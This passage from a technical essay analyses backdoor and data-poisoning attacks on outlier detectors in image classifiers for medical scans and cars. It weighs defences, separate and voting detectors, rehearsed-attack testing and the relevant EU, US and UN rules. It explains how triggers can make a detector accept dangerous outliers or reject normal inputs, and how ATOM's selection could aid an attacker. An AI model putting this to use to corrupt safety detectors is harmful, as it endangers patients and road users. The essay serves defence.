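The fixed set probably failed because ImageNet photographs look nothing like brain scans, so the network could learn to reject them without learning the boundary between normal and abnormal scans.

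This resistance makes the detector much less accurate on clean scans. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, catching 95% of abnormal scans would mean wrongly rejecting about 74% of normal ones with RODEO, but only about 0.3% with MSAD. Few hospitals could accept that to guard against an attack that might never happen. Part of the loss comes from training on altered images. On CT scans of the head, this training lowered RODEO's AUROC on clean images from 96.1% to 87.3%, but raised it under attack from 0.0% to 68.6%.

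Both papers test evasion, not poisoning. The training could still help if some of BATOD's effect comes from evasion, because its out-triggers are small changes like those used in the training. But the poisoned examples would train the network to respond to the same changes. For their scanner tests, Mirzaei and colleagues built backdoored networks using this kind of training, so it doesn't necessarily prevent a backdoor.

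Because ATOM selects difficult outliers, it could even help an attacker who hides familiar images in the outlier set. Those images would appear at the familiar end of ATOM's list. For CIFAR-10, ATOM skips the first eighth of the list, or 50,000 images, and trains on 100,000 of the rest. It could therefore skip all the familiar images if there were 20,000 of them, but if there were 80,000, as many as 30,000 could be used in training, raising their share from 20% of the candidates to 30% of the outliers ATOM trains on.

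### A detector the attacker has to corrupt separately

A detector that shares less with the classifier gives the attacker more work. How much it helps depends on what the developer separates:

| What is separate | Attack it should stop | What can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only, as with an autoencoder trained on the same images | Contradictory labels that make the classifier unsure | The autoencoder can learn triggers, or an unknown class that the attacker added |
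| Labels, as with features learned without them | Mislabelling that changes the features | Poisoned pictures can still make a trigger or a new class seem familiar |
| Training and reference images | Poison that reaches only the classifier's data | Both detector and classifier still use the same camera |
| Supplier | A backdoor planted by the classifier's supplier | Both suppliers may have downloaded the same public images |
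| Sensor, such as lidar | A printed pattern that only the camera can see | Lidar says little about an object's class, and an attacker might poison its network too |

Replacing the weights is therefore not enough. The reference images, even those for a foundation model, also need to come from a source the attacker can't reach.

Neither the BATOD nor the BadSAD experiments show how well a clean, separate detector protects a poisoned classifier. It should help, but estimating how much would require a test.

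Adding a second detector also changes the false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images and their errors are independent, rejecting whenever either one objects raises the rate to 9.75%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer has to raise both thresholds until each wrongly rejects about 2.5%. Each detector then misses more outliers. The table estimates the share of outliers accepted, using bell curves again and assuming that the two detectors miss outliers independently:

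| AUROC of each detector | One detector | Two detectors | Two detectors, one of them accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 59% | 50% | 71% |
| 97.0% | 16% | 6% | 24% |

With good detectors, adding a second one limits the damage considerably, because a corrupted detector on its own would accept nearly all triggered outliers. Real detectors have trouble with the same difficult cases, such as fog, so the gain would be smaller than in the table.

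The rule for combining the detectors matters just as much. If either of two detectors can reject an image, an attacker can cause needless braking by corrupting just one. Requiring both to reject it lets an attacker get an obstacle accepted by corrupting one. With three detectors and a majority vote, the attacker has to corrupt two for either purpose. If the three are independent and each rejects 5% of familiar images, the majority vote would reject only about 0.7%, though a car would need the computing power to run them all.

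Disagreements between detectors are useful evidence. For example, if a separate detector repeatedly rejects objects that the main detector accepts at one junction, engineers have a reason to look at those frames, even though the main detector's log looks normal.

Karunanayake and colleagues argue for a single defence that handles both outliers and attacks on the classifier. It would be simpler to build, need less computation and be easier to maintain, and they cite the security principle that small, simple mechanisms are easiest to protect. These advantages matter, especially on a vehicle's limited hardware. But their argument concerns altered inputs, not poisoned training data. If one network does both jobs, one poisoned dataset can corrupt both, so separate defences seem worth the extra complexity for this threat.

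### What to test before relying on it

A safety case should include a rehearsed attack. The developer trains a copy of the system on data with a known trigger, then checks whether cleaning, scanning and repair work when the people running them don't know what to look for. The rehearsal should cover poison that makes the detector wrongly accept or wrongly reject inputs, as well as mislabelled unknown classes, which need no trigger.

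The developer should report the results at the threshold the system will actually use, not only as AUROCs. At a minimum, the report needs these counts:

- how many outliers the detector accepts, with and without an in-trigger
- how many inliers it rejects, with and without an out-trigger
- how many triggered images lead to a harmful classifier output that the detector also accepts
- how all of these change when the same triggers go into a cleanly trained network

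The third count gives the joint failure rate under attack. The last separates the effect of poisoning from that of evasion, which the published BATOD results don't do. Tests for a vehicle should include some triggers that are printed and filmed with a moving camera.

Passing these tests shows only that the system resists the triggers the developer tried. The safety case should therefore also cover what happens if the detector fails completely. In simulation, engineers can force the detector to accept every input, then to reject every input, and measure the resulting accidents and needless fallbacks. If the system is unacceptably dangerous when the detector accepts everything, its safety depends on keeping the training data clean. Engineers have to rerun all the tests after each retraining.

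### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components. It also allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. It does not require them to use an outlier detector, or to make one independent of the classifier.

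The Act as adopted in 2024 was to apply from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. Under either date, Article 15 does not bind the makers of these devices as of December 2026, but existing device law already requires them to manage risks and protect software against unauthorised access.

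Since March 2023, the United States has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to submit plans for handling cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance on AI devices lists data poisoning as a threat to consider.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves mainly to vehicle-approval law. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system that covers risks from suppliers. That general duty could extend to poisoned training data, but the regulation sets no specific test for it. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance for cars is voluntary.

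UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to fall back on a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. This protects people only if the system makes the request, and an in-trigger can stop an outlier detector from prompting it.
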